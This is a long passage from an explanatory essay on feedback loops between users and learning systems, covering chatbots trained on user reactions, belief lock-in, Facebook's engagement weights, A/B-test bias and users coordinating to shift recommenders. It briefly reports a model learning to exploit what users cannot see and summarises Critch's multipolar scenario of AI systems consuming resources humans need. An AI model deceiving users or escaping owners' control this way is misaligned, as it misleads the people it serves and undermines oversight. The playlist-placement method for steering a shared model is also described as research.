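The models that judged themselves improved quickly in the first week and then declined. An earlier version of the separate judge did worse than the one in the table because it scored politeness as success. One customer asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the model warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction the top score. Three of five deployments collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night.

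The improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five deployments stayed near the best possible score for two weeks, but their scores fell later even though their lessons remained almost entirely correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with more than 20 when lessons were accepted based on the true outcome, and this may be the reason.

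In a customer-service test called τ²-bench, the simulated customers could not see the database that showed whether the model had really changed a booking or refunded an order. They often thanked the model sincerely after it had failed, a problem that no interpretation of their reactions can solve. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted were failures. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days.

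Some of that decline has another cause, because the share also fell, to 13 per cent, when the model learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes concerned airline bookings, and the model got worse at other tasks. With three deployments per condition, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent is not statistically significant. On airline tasks alone, the difference was much clearer, at 2 per cent against 35 per cent.

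All the customers were simulated, and the models were tiny by current standards. In WebShop, "collapse" mostly meant that the model had stopped pressing the "buy" button, a simple habit that a few examples could teach or undo. The problem of invisible outcomes is more general, and also occurred in the flight bookings studied by Williams and colleagues. There the model learned to exploit what users could not see, but in these simulations models could learn the wrong lessons without any deception.

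### Could a shared chatbot fix everyone's beliefs?

Chatbots may also feed users' opinions back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs through training and repeat them with apparent authority, and that people then hold those beliefs more firmly and pass them back to the models. The worry is that a whole population settles on a false belief and stops responding to evidence, whereas model collapse, which involves a similar cycle, concerns the quality of text.

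In one mathematical model, $n$ users and one chatbot try to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone steadily receives noisy evidence. In each round, the chatbot adds the users' beliefs to its own, giving each user's confidence a weight of $\lambda_1$, and every user adds the chatbot's belief with a weight of $\lambda_2$. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions again when those opinions return through the chatbot.

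One unit of confidence in the chatbot thus returns to it as $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units. If this product is 0.8, the echoes add up to about five times the original confidence. People become far too confident, but new evidence still leads them to the truth. If the product is 1.2, the echo grows by a fifth each time it returns, while new evidence arrives at a constant rate. Errors in the earliest evidence grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will almost surely never reach the truth.

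Qiu and colleagues consider the condition $n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$ fairly weak, because with 100 users it requires weights of only just over 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how the chatbot combines opinions. If it averaged its users, giving each a weight of 1/100, the product would equal $\lambda_2$, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and knowledge from sources other than users would also work against lock-in.

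They also simulated 100 people with a language model. In each round, another copy of the model read everyone's opinions on a contested topic, such as whether a shrinking population is good for the young, and summarized them in the role of an expert. The simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale. The researchers didn't retrain the model, and they instructed the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the simulation mainly illustrates the mechanism.

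The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new model version arrived. Variety began to fall faster after all three updates they could examine. When they followed the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The overall trend was also mixed, with variety falling among GPT-4 users and rising among GPT-3.5 users.

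Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and people may use it for different tasks. Messages about fewer subjects also don't show that people's beliefs have become fixed, let alone that those beliefs are false. Randomly assigning people to different versions would be a better test, and the companies that run the chatbots are in the best position to do it.

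### Do personal agents train on their users?

Personal agents could supply much richer evidence about people than chat does. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. ChatGPT Plus subscribers have also had access to dots since 2 December.

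Companies document reasonably well whether they train on ordinary conversations by default. The companies behind most major chatbots train on consumer conversations unless people opt out, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, but does not train on business customers' data by default. Opting out doesn't affect data that OpenAI has already used, and some users complained in September that the training setting had switched back on by itself.

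Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) advises people to check whether the agent's work trains OpenAI's models, which implies that a training setting also applies to dots. Such a setting controls whether OpenAI may use the data, but users can't tell from it whether their approvals, corrections or return visits become a reward signal, or how soon these affect a new model. If OpenAI does use them this way, they will be an unreliable sign of success, as when customers thanked a failed agent, because a dot does much of its work in a browser on OpenAI's computers while its user is doing something else.

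## Why does the company not steer the loop?

An obvious objection to the claim that no party steers the loop is that the company does. OpenAI decides whether its users' approvals become a reward signal, and the users can't tell what it decided. Companies that run feeds similarly choose what their systems predict, how much a comment counts compared with a click, and when to retrain. Companies can also reverse a change that goes wrong, as OpenAI did with its flattering update and Cursor did with Composer's faulty rewards, and they can turn the system off in an emergency.

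### How far can a company move people?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this kind of influence. Let $z(u)$ be something about a user $u$ that an investigator cares about, such as how many minutes of cookery videos she watches a day. Let $z_f(u)$ be what it would be if the company took action $f$, such as switching to another ranking. The company's performative power over $n$ users is then

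$$P = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\big|z_f(u) - z(u)\big|.$$

$P$ is the largest average change in people's behaviour that any action $f$ open to the company would cause. If the action with the largest effect would change half of the users' cookery viewing by 10 minutes a day and leave the rest alone, the company's power over cookery viewing is 5 minutes a day. An outsider can get a lower bound on $P$ by measuring the average effect of any single action, without knowing what the company wants or how its system works.

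Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with very little performative power gains almost nothing by trying to make its users more predictable, and does about as well by learning from their existing behaviour. They compare such a company to a small seller who has to accept the market price. They also model people, such as video makers, who adapt to a platform's predictions. A monopoly has the most power over these creators, especially if it can personalise its decisions, because they will accept any adjustment that still leaves them better off than quitting the platform. If two platforms offer identical services, creators can switch, and neither platform has any power. Real platforms are rarely that interchangeable, since a creator who leaves one usually loses her audience.

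In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power in online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension and search the web as usual. For each search, the extension randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the first three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

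Google's top result normally got 43 per cent of the clicks. That fell to 24 per cent when the extension moved the result down one place, and to about 16 per cent when it moved the result down two. On the few searches where Google shows a shopping box, a result that dropped one place below advertisements and boxes got 66 per cent fewer clicks than it would have at the top of a page without them.

The experiment tested a milder version of a change for which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had moved rival price-comparison sites down its results and put its own service in a prominent box. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner calculate what such a change could do to a rival that gets 80 per cent of its visits through Google, 70 per cent of them while it is among the top two results. If the average loss in those positions is four fifths of 66 per cent, Google can influence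 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 per cent, of the rival's traffic.

The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone, although the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. More important for the loop, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so every order it tried was close to a stable point. A search engine retrained on raw clicks would therefore tend to keep almost any ranking it started with. Clicks did contain some information about relevance, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were put there.

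A company can therefore change people's behaviour a great deal, at least from one click to the next. But performative power measures only the size of the effect, not its direction. A company whose changes had large effects that it couldn't predict would score as high as one that could choose the outcome. To steer the loop, a company also has to be able to predict where it will lead.

### What an A/B test misses

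Companies mostly use A/B tests to predict the effects of changes to their systems. These tests are often short (the one for Kuaishou's profile system lasted seven days), and the groups they compare usually share a model.

Suppose a company tests a new ranker on 1 per cent of its users. The new ranker promotes videos with a high predicted watch time much more strongly than the old one does. Both rankers use predictions from the same model, which the company retrains on all users' behaviour, so 99 per cent of the log comes from people using the old ranker. In the notation of Hardt's watch-time example, let the stable part $s$ be 2 minutes, and let each predicted minute add 0.2 minutes of watch time under the old ranker and 0.8 under the new one. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles where it equals the average watch time of all users.

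| Share of users with the new ranker | Prediction | Watch time, old ranker | Watch time, new ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 | – |
| 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100% | 10.0 | – | 10.0 |

The test would lead the company to expect the new ranker to raise watch time from 2.5 to 4 minutes. It would rise to 10 minutes after a full launch, because the model would then learn only from behaviour that the new ranker has amplified. Testing on half of the users helps little. Giving the new ranker its own model would not be enough either. Watch time would then be 4 minutes in the first round, 5.2 in the second and 6.2 in the third, so a test that ended after three rounds would still miss more than half of the rise. If the new ranker amplified anger instead of watch time, the company would also underestimate the increase in anger.

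*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the error from shared data "symbiosis bias". It focuses mainly on cases where one algorithm benefits from another's exploration. An algorithm that tries out unfamiliar items makes some bad recommendations, while its competitor learns from the results without having to make those recommendations itself. In the paper's simulation, 100 users chose from a growing stock of items over 100 rounds. The researchers compared how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations in a test with how often they did when everyone had that algorithm. In the worst cases, the test exaggerated the rate nearly tenfold. The error usually shrank as the share of users with the new algorithm grew.

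They tried three remedies, and in the simulation each reduced the error:

- The company can train each algorithm only on data from its own users.
- It can also divide the items, so that each group of users sees a separate stock.
- It can assign whole clusters of similar users to one algorithm, so that most of what an algorithm learns about a cluster comes from that cluster.

The first two leave each algorithm with less data to learn from. A new ranker with 1 per cent of the data might look bad for that reason alone, so the company would have to give the old ranker an equally small share for comparison. Clusters avoid this problem but make the estimates noisier.

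Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a live experiment on a large commercial recommender, which boosted recently published items in some countries but not others. People in the countries without the boost also turned to recent items, more so where their tastes overlapped with those of the boosted countries. The results of the extra exploration had apparently spread through the shared training data. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous.

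Companies know about the difficulty. Brennan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, cite research by Microsoft, Netflix, Meta, LinkedIn and Tencent on feedback in live tests. A platform can observe something close to the full loop if it randomises whole countries and retrains separately in each. But each model then has less data to train on, and the test takes months, so the platform probably uses the ordinary test for most product changes.

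### Waiting for users to learn

Google did wait in one case, and it changed its business as a result. If a search page carries more ads, people click on more of them at first. Later they may learn to ignore the ads, which the industry calls ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this.

For about three months, they gave one group of users a changed page, for example one with more advertisements, while a control group kept the usual page. Then both groups got identical pages, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned during the three months. The equivalent in the experiment on X's feed would be to separate $h$, the lasting effect of past selections, from $c$, the effect of what the algorithm is selecting now.

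The drawback is that researchers can't see anything until the end. So Google added a second group, chosen anew at random each day from people who normally saw the usual page. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same changed page and differed only in what they had seen before. Comparing the two let the researchers follow the learning as it happened. For ten changes to the advertisements, people's readiness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The viewer in the two-line model would behave this way if she learned at a constant rate while the app stayed fixed.

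*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper behind this account, found that the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked caused the change. People learned to look away from advertisements after encountering ones that were irrelevant or led to poor pages. Google gave more weight to quality in its advertising auctions and, over two years, cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

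This is the clearest public case of a company that saw its users learning, preferred a different outcome and brought it about. It was also an unusually easy case, because Google wanted to know only whether people would keep clicking on advertisements, and it had a financial interest in the answer. Even so, each study took months and yielded a single data point. Hohnhold and colleagues also found changes to the page's design much harder to predict, and they point out that an experiment on users can't capture how advertisers will react.

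According to Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a holdout group of users out of all of them to measure their cumulative effect over the longer term. One such group made a nine-year study of advertising possible. But users in a holdout group still read posts by people who are adapting to the current algorithm, and Facebook's best-documented failure came from this adaptation.

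### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour exchanges between friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research on well-being and expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company had a second motive, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. One data scientist later wrote that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined".

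Facebook turned the aim into a points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The system then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, which draws on the same leak, reports 15 points for a plain comment and 30 for one with a picture, video or link. On either account, one comment outweighed a dozen likes. Facebook adjusted the weights partly on the basis of a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful, according to a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station.

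By the company's own measures, the change did much of what it was supposed to do. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but in surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

The weights had also changed what was worth writing. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook had counted all of them as significant, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti said that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In April 2019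 Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent, explicitly because of the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

So within fifteen months Facebook could see a good part of the loop, including the part that A/B tests on users tend to miss. What it did next better shows whether it was steering. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed that Facebook limit posts that reach people through long chains of reshares. Staff later focused on a component that boosted a post if people further down such a chain seemed likely to share or comment on it. Early tests showed that weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

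When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the fix to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but she wrote to colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook made other corrections. CBS News reports that the company cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in September 2020, to zero. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

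Facebook disputed this account. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company also argued, in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that engaging with friends and family on its platform is better for people's well-being than the alternative. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, denied that the company wilfully ignored inconvenient research and wrote that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff warned, in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*,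 that the leaked documents are easy to misread without knowing how employees post internally.

These replies are fair about the effect on the world's politics, because the parties were describing their own motives, BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and nobody has published a comparison with a Facebook that kept the old weights. The documents are much stronger evidence about the company. They show that the new weights were powerful enough for parties in several countries to say they had changed their posts because of them, an effect Facebook had not intended. They also show that by then Facebook did not allow a fix for the harm to reduce the points, even though the points were supposed to measure progress towards well-being.

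### Who chooses the destination?

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped that its emphasis on engagement would bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how this might backfire. That explains why Facebook was surprised at first, but not why it was cautious in 2020, when it knew of a harm and had a fix. The obstacle then was the value it placed on MSI.

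A metric of this kind lets a company compare two versions of its product without deciding what it wants its users, or its publishers, to be like in five years. Each team can keep whichever version scores better, and hundreds of such decisions move the product in a direction that nobody proposed. Relying on the metric might be just a bad habit that a more thoughtful chief executive could drop, or it might be that any company that tried would lose business to its competitors.

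Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made a general argument of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). He calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it leads to much the same result whoever fills the roles in it. In his main story, companies hand more and more of their production and management over to AI systems, which trade with one another faster than people can follow. A company that holds back loses business to those that don't. Together the companies end up consuming resources that humans need to survive, though no person or machine intended this. Critch concludes that checking each participant's intentions isn't enough, because the danger comes from how the participants interact.

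Suppose the head of ranking for a feed accepts fewer comments in exchange for calmer posts. By this argument, roughly, if her company judges managers by comments, it replaces her with someone who wants more comments. If the company also accepts fewer comments, some of its users and advertisers go to a rival that hasn't, and the rival's feed becomes the one most people see.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with Critch in the discussion of the essay. He argued that if companies had AI systems that did what their owners wanted, they could compete almost as well as companies that ignored human values. The disaster in the story would then come mainly from AI systems that fail to serve their owners. Critch thought the competitive disadvantage would be larger. Their disagreement therefore depends on how much a company loses by aiming for something other than growth. For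 a feed, that loss can be partly measured.

The measured results are mixed. Google halved its mobile advertisements and reported no loss, and engagement rose slightly in Facebook's experiment with less borderline nudity, so competition gave neither company a reason to carry on as before. Zuckerberg evidently expected a wider change to reshares to hurt the company, but the documents quoted by Hagey and Horwitz don't include an estimate of the loss.

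Facebook is also an awkward example for Critch because Zuckerberg, its chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, which makes him unusually hard to replace. He had more freedom to set his company's direction than almost any other manager in the industry, and in 2018 he made a change that he expected to reduce the time people spent on the site. Twitter fits the argument better. It was sold in October 2022 to an owner with very different views, but the ranking code it published the following spring still scored posts by predicted engagement. One sale is weak evidence, though, and the new owner may have wanted engagement too.

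This is in tension with the theory of performative power, in which competition protects people from a platform. Rivals limit how far a company can push its users and creators, but they also make it harder for the company to give up engagement for their sake. A monopoly has the most power to steer and the most freedom to choose the direction, but the theory gives no reason to expect that it would choose well.

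### Is a company responsible for a loop it does not steer?

Six months before the Journal's articles, Clegg had argued in *You and the Algorithm* (2021) that users help create what they see. He objected to portrayals of people as powerless victims of manipulative machines. The full essay, which the Australian site SmartCompany republished, compares a feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks, since the algorithm works with the friends, groups and pages that a user has chosen. City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quotes his call to "look at ourselves in the mirror". He also conceded that companies should be more open about their algorithms and give users more control, and Facebook made it easier to switch to a chronological feed when the essay came out.

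Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user* replied that Clegg assumes everyone is rational and makes free, informed decisions. Matias and Wright read him as arguing that the algorithm is predictable and people are not, so Facebook bears less responsibility for how its algorithms behave and should police its users more closely instead of accepting regulation of its algorithms.

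Clegg is right that users help to cause their feeds, since the loop wouldn't exist otherwise. But in his analogy the shopper knows what she is buying and what the cook will do with it. An internal Facebook report from December 2019, which CBS News describes, said that people who commented on a post to express dissatisfaction didn't know that the algorithm counted this as meaningful engagement and would show them similar posts. It also said that users had told Facebook what they wanted to see more of, and that the company had ignored this for "business reasons".

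The analogy also leaves out other people's influence on a viewer's feed. The feed depends on a model trained on data from millions of strangers, on publishers who have learned what the model ranks highly, and on weights that apply to every user. The viewer can choose her own ingredients, but she had no part in setting those weights, such as the one that made a comment worth thirty likes.

A company can also be responsible for effects it does not steer. Factory owners who let waste into a river usually don't want to poison anyone downstream, and they may not know exactly where the waste will go. People still hold them responsible if they could have foreseen or discovered the harm and could have prevented it at a reasonable cost. By this standard, the case against Facebook gets stronger over time. In January 2018 few people would have predicted that a formula meant to bring families together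 would lead Polish parties to turn negative. After the report of April 2019 the company knew that some parties said it had, and by the following spring it had tested a partial remedy. In his reply to the Journal, Clegg referred to difficult trade-offs between "choices we might make", which acknowledges that the company had choices.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for a company than for its users, because the company decides how long its tests last, which data its algorithms share and whether anyone asks publishers what they are doing differently. Google's advertising studies show that a company can find out how people adapt when it wants to. The parties should answer for the attacks they wrote, but Facebook should still answer for rewarding those attacks with a larger audience. A company that knows it can't predict the effect of new weights has more reason to introduce them in a few countries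 first, watch what publishers do as well as what users click on, and keep the old version ready.

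## Can users, outsiders or regulators steer the loop?

If a company has no outcome in mind for its feed's users, someone else might choose one. The viewer with the bicycles knows what she would like to watch, campaigners know what they want to keep away from teenagers, and a government can fine a company that ignores it. All of them start from a weaker position than the company, because they don't have its logs and can't change its ranking weights themselves.

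### Buttons and written requests

Most feeds have a button for rejecting a video. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested four of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers, who installed an extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. According to 9to5Google, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing at all in a control group. Research assistants and a machine-learning model then judged which later recommendations resembled a video the volunteer had rejected. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports how many of these unwanted recommendations each control prevented:

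| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had ignored how its systems work. The two sides disagree partly about what the buttons are for. Someone who rejects a video may be tired of the whole subject or may just dislike that video, and has no way to tell YouTube which. Mozilla counted every similar recommendation as a failure, which is a strict test for a button meant to reject one video. One volunteer removed a video about the medical effects of a weekly habit of eating cookie dough, and was still getting videos with nearly identical titles three months later.

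*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found a stronger effect with automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic and then used a single method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" on the homepage worked best, removing 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations there on average, although the suggestions next to videos barely changed. Much of the gap between 11 and 88 per cent is probably due to effort, since people, unlike automated accounts, get bored of clicking. In an accompanying survey, 44 per cent of American users didn't know that the button existed.

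Kaplan and colleagues used automated accounts to test the same kind of button on TikTok in 2026. They warn that real people may be less persistent than the automated accounts, but may also change their feeds in another way when they come across something they like. They add that TikTok may adjust how strongly the button works. A user who has learned how often to press it may therefore have to learn again, without knowing anything has changed.

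Some newer controls accept requests in ordinary language. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics Instagram has inferred from a user's viewing of short videos and lets her type what she wants more or less of. Two months later Threads, also owned by Meta, added "Dear Algo", which adjusts a user's feed for three days after she posts a request. These controls address a weakness of implicit feedback, because a written request can distinguish between "no more of this video" and "no more of this subject". A user can also write it when she isn't in the middle of a session she would rather have ended.

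Meta announced both features without publishing measurements of how much they change a feed. In a convincing test, similar to Mozilla's, the company would act on some users' requests, ignore others', and check several months later whether the two groups' feeds still differed. The difference might not last, because the system keeps collecting clicks and users may keep clicking on what they asked not to see.

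### Clicking to train the feed

Users can also act strategically, by choosing what to click partly for its effect on later recommendations. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that such behaviour would be "relatively limited", if it existed at all, because few people can work out how a complicated system will respond. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for it with a music player they had built.

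The final sample had 657 people. They all heard randomly chosen songs, so their behaviour could not affect what they heard during the sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the study was about the general population's taste. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no such information.

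Participants who had heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who had heard about listening time rated 6.4. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to sort through songs faster.

The effect of expecting recommendations is more convincing than the effect of the remark about likes, because people might have taken the remark as an instruction. If they had been adapting to the algorithm for their own benefit, the remark should also have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign that it did. But it is hard to explain by obedience alone why participants who had heard about listening time gave fewer ratings than those who had heard nothing, since nobody had mentioned ratings to them.

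About 47 per cent of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and the question gave examples of such tricks. Some participants keep several YouTube accounts, in one case so that links from friends don't affect the recommendations, and others use a private window for things they only want to check. One participant clicks "like" on videos they dislike, and sometimes leaves the room while one is playing, to be "purposefully unpredictable".

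This makes data harder to interpret. Suppose our viewer also enjoys cat videos but finishes only 20 per cent of them, because she has noticed that finishing one brings her ten more. The company is now considering a ranking algorithm that shows at most one cat video an hour. From her record, the company would expect her to finish 20 per cent of those too, but she might finish 80 per cent, because she would no longer have a reason to hold back. Propensity weighting would not correct this error, because it assumes that her response to a given video is the same under any algorithm.

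Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that when users behave strategically, a company that uses their data to predict what would happen under a different algorithm can get arbitrarily bad predictions. A more flexible model of its users can even leave the company worse off. Strategic behaviour can help the company as long as it keeps its current algorithm, because people compensate for the algorithm's faults. Live tests can also mislead the company, because likes may rise after a change either because people enjoy the new recommendations or because they are trying to correct them.

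A company could respond by relying on a signal that users don't yet control, such as scrolling speed, until users learn to control that too. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry propose giving people less reason to strategise, for example by offering several algorithms or a direct way to give feedback. On this argument, a written request that reliably works would also benefit the company, since users could watch what they like without worrying about the consequences.

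### When a minority hides its tastes

Strategic users can also make things worse for each other. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users. Nearly 60 said they acted to shape their feeds, and 28 said they would watch a wider range of videos in a private mode that left no record. Some avoided videos they liked because they didn't want them to "clog" the feed.

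In the accompanying mathematical model, people first watch a varied selection while the system learns who they are, and then get recommendations based on what they watched. The company wants exactly what its users want, but it assumes their early choices reflect their real tastes. Under these conditions, members of a minority exaggerate their distinctive tastes and may skip mainstream videos they would enjoy.

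The habit can sustain itself. Suppose 10 per cent of new users are bicycle fans and the rest are football fans, and both groups like comedy equally, so that everyone has an 80 per cent chance of watching a comedy clip. Whether someone watches the clip then gives the system no information about which group they belong to. If half the bicycle fans start skipping every comedy clip, the system will learn from its data that a person who skips one has a 25 per cent chance of being a bicycle fan, while a person who watches one has only a 5 per cent chance. A bicycle fan who watches comedy because she likes it will now look more like a football fan than she did before, which gives her a reason to start skipping it too.

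Haupt and colleagues suggest three remedies, all of which require action by the company. It could promise not to use universally popular videos as evidence, so that bicycle fans could watch the comedian without a penalty. It could assume that minorities are somewhat larger than they appear in the data, at the risk of misclassifying more of the majority. Or it could choose the first videos it shows to new users more carefully. Users acting separately can protect their own feeds to some extent, but they have no way to agree to stop.

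### Two hundred playlists

A group that does coordinate can try to change how the shared model behaves towards everyone, by agreeing on how to change the data they supply for its training. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested it on a model that the music service Deezer has used to suggest the next songs for a playlist. They trained the model on nearly a million playlists by American Spotify users. In their scenario, fans of a little-known artist each add one new song to one of their own playlists.

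Where a fan places the new song in her playlist matters a great deal. If she puts it after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists, it barely changes the data on what follows that hit. But nearly half of all the songs in the data appeared only once. If she puts the new song directly after the rarest song in her playlist, that placement may supply most of the evidence about what should follow the rare song. The model can then recommend the new song to other people whose playlists resemble that part of hers.

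Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success by amplification, which is the share of other people's playlists that get the song as a recommendation, divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed. The last column below multiplies amplification by the share the fans changed, to give the share of other people's playlists that get the recommendation.

| Playlists changed | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Other playlists that get the song |
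|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

The method's highest amplification was about 25. The song then got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. Larger groups did better with another method, which concentrates their effort on similar contexts by placing the new song just before popular ones.

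The fans need to know which songs are rare, but they don't need access to the model. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from public stream counts. Although the counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017, a group with 1 per cent of the playlists still achieved over 85 per cent of the amplification it would have had with perfect information.

By the working definition of steering, these fans come closer than anyone else outside the company. They have a precise goal, a means of reaching it and enough information to use it. But the goal concerns only one song, and the experiment covers one round of training and doesn't include listeners' reactions. In Hardt's model of retraining, the effect of the starting point fades if people's tastes are stable, so a song that nobody enjoyed would probably be recommended less once the fans stopped. A song that people grew to like by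 hearing it might continue to be recommended. Deezer could also look for such groups and discount their playlists.

### Whose goal does a coordinated minority serve?

The song the fans choose is recommended to people who never agreed to the plan. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that the model remained nearly as good at predicting which songs people had put in their playlists, and that the new song displaced recommendations for artists at all levels of popularity. So the harm to any one artist or listener was small, at least when only one group did this. If hundreds of groups did the same, they would compete for the same rare contexts, and the combined effect might be much larger.

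The method can help any artist, not only a struggling one. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a star's fans could use it to increase an existing advantage, as could one person who controls many playlists. A record company with 200 accounts would get the same result as 200 sincere fans. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) examines a more sympathetic case, in which users cooperate to promote content that a recommender suppresses. Earlier research found that some people believe platforms suppress posts by marginalised users, and act to counter it. Here too, the group's success depends on how well it coordinates, not on how many other users would support its goal.

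One way to reduce this problem is to work through people who already have some responsibility for a community. Matias (2023) did this in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, working with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a Reddit forum that had over 14 million subscribers. The moderators worried about articles from news sites that readers often reported as inaccurate. They could not change Reddit's ranking algorithm, but they could post a message at the top of a discussion.

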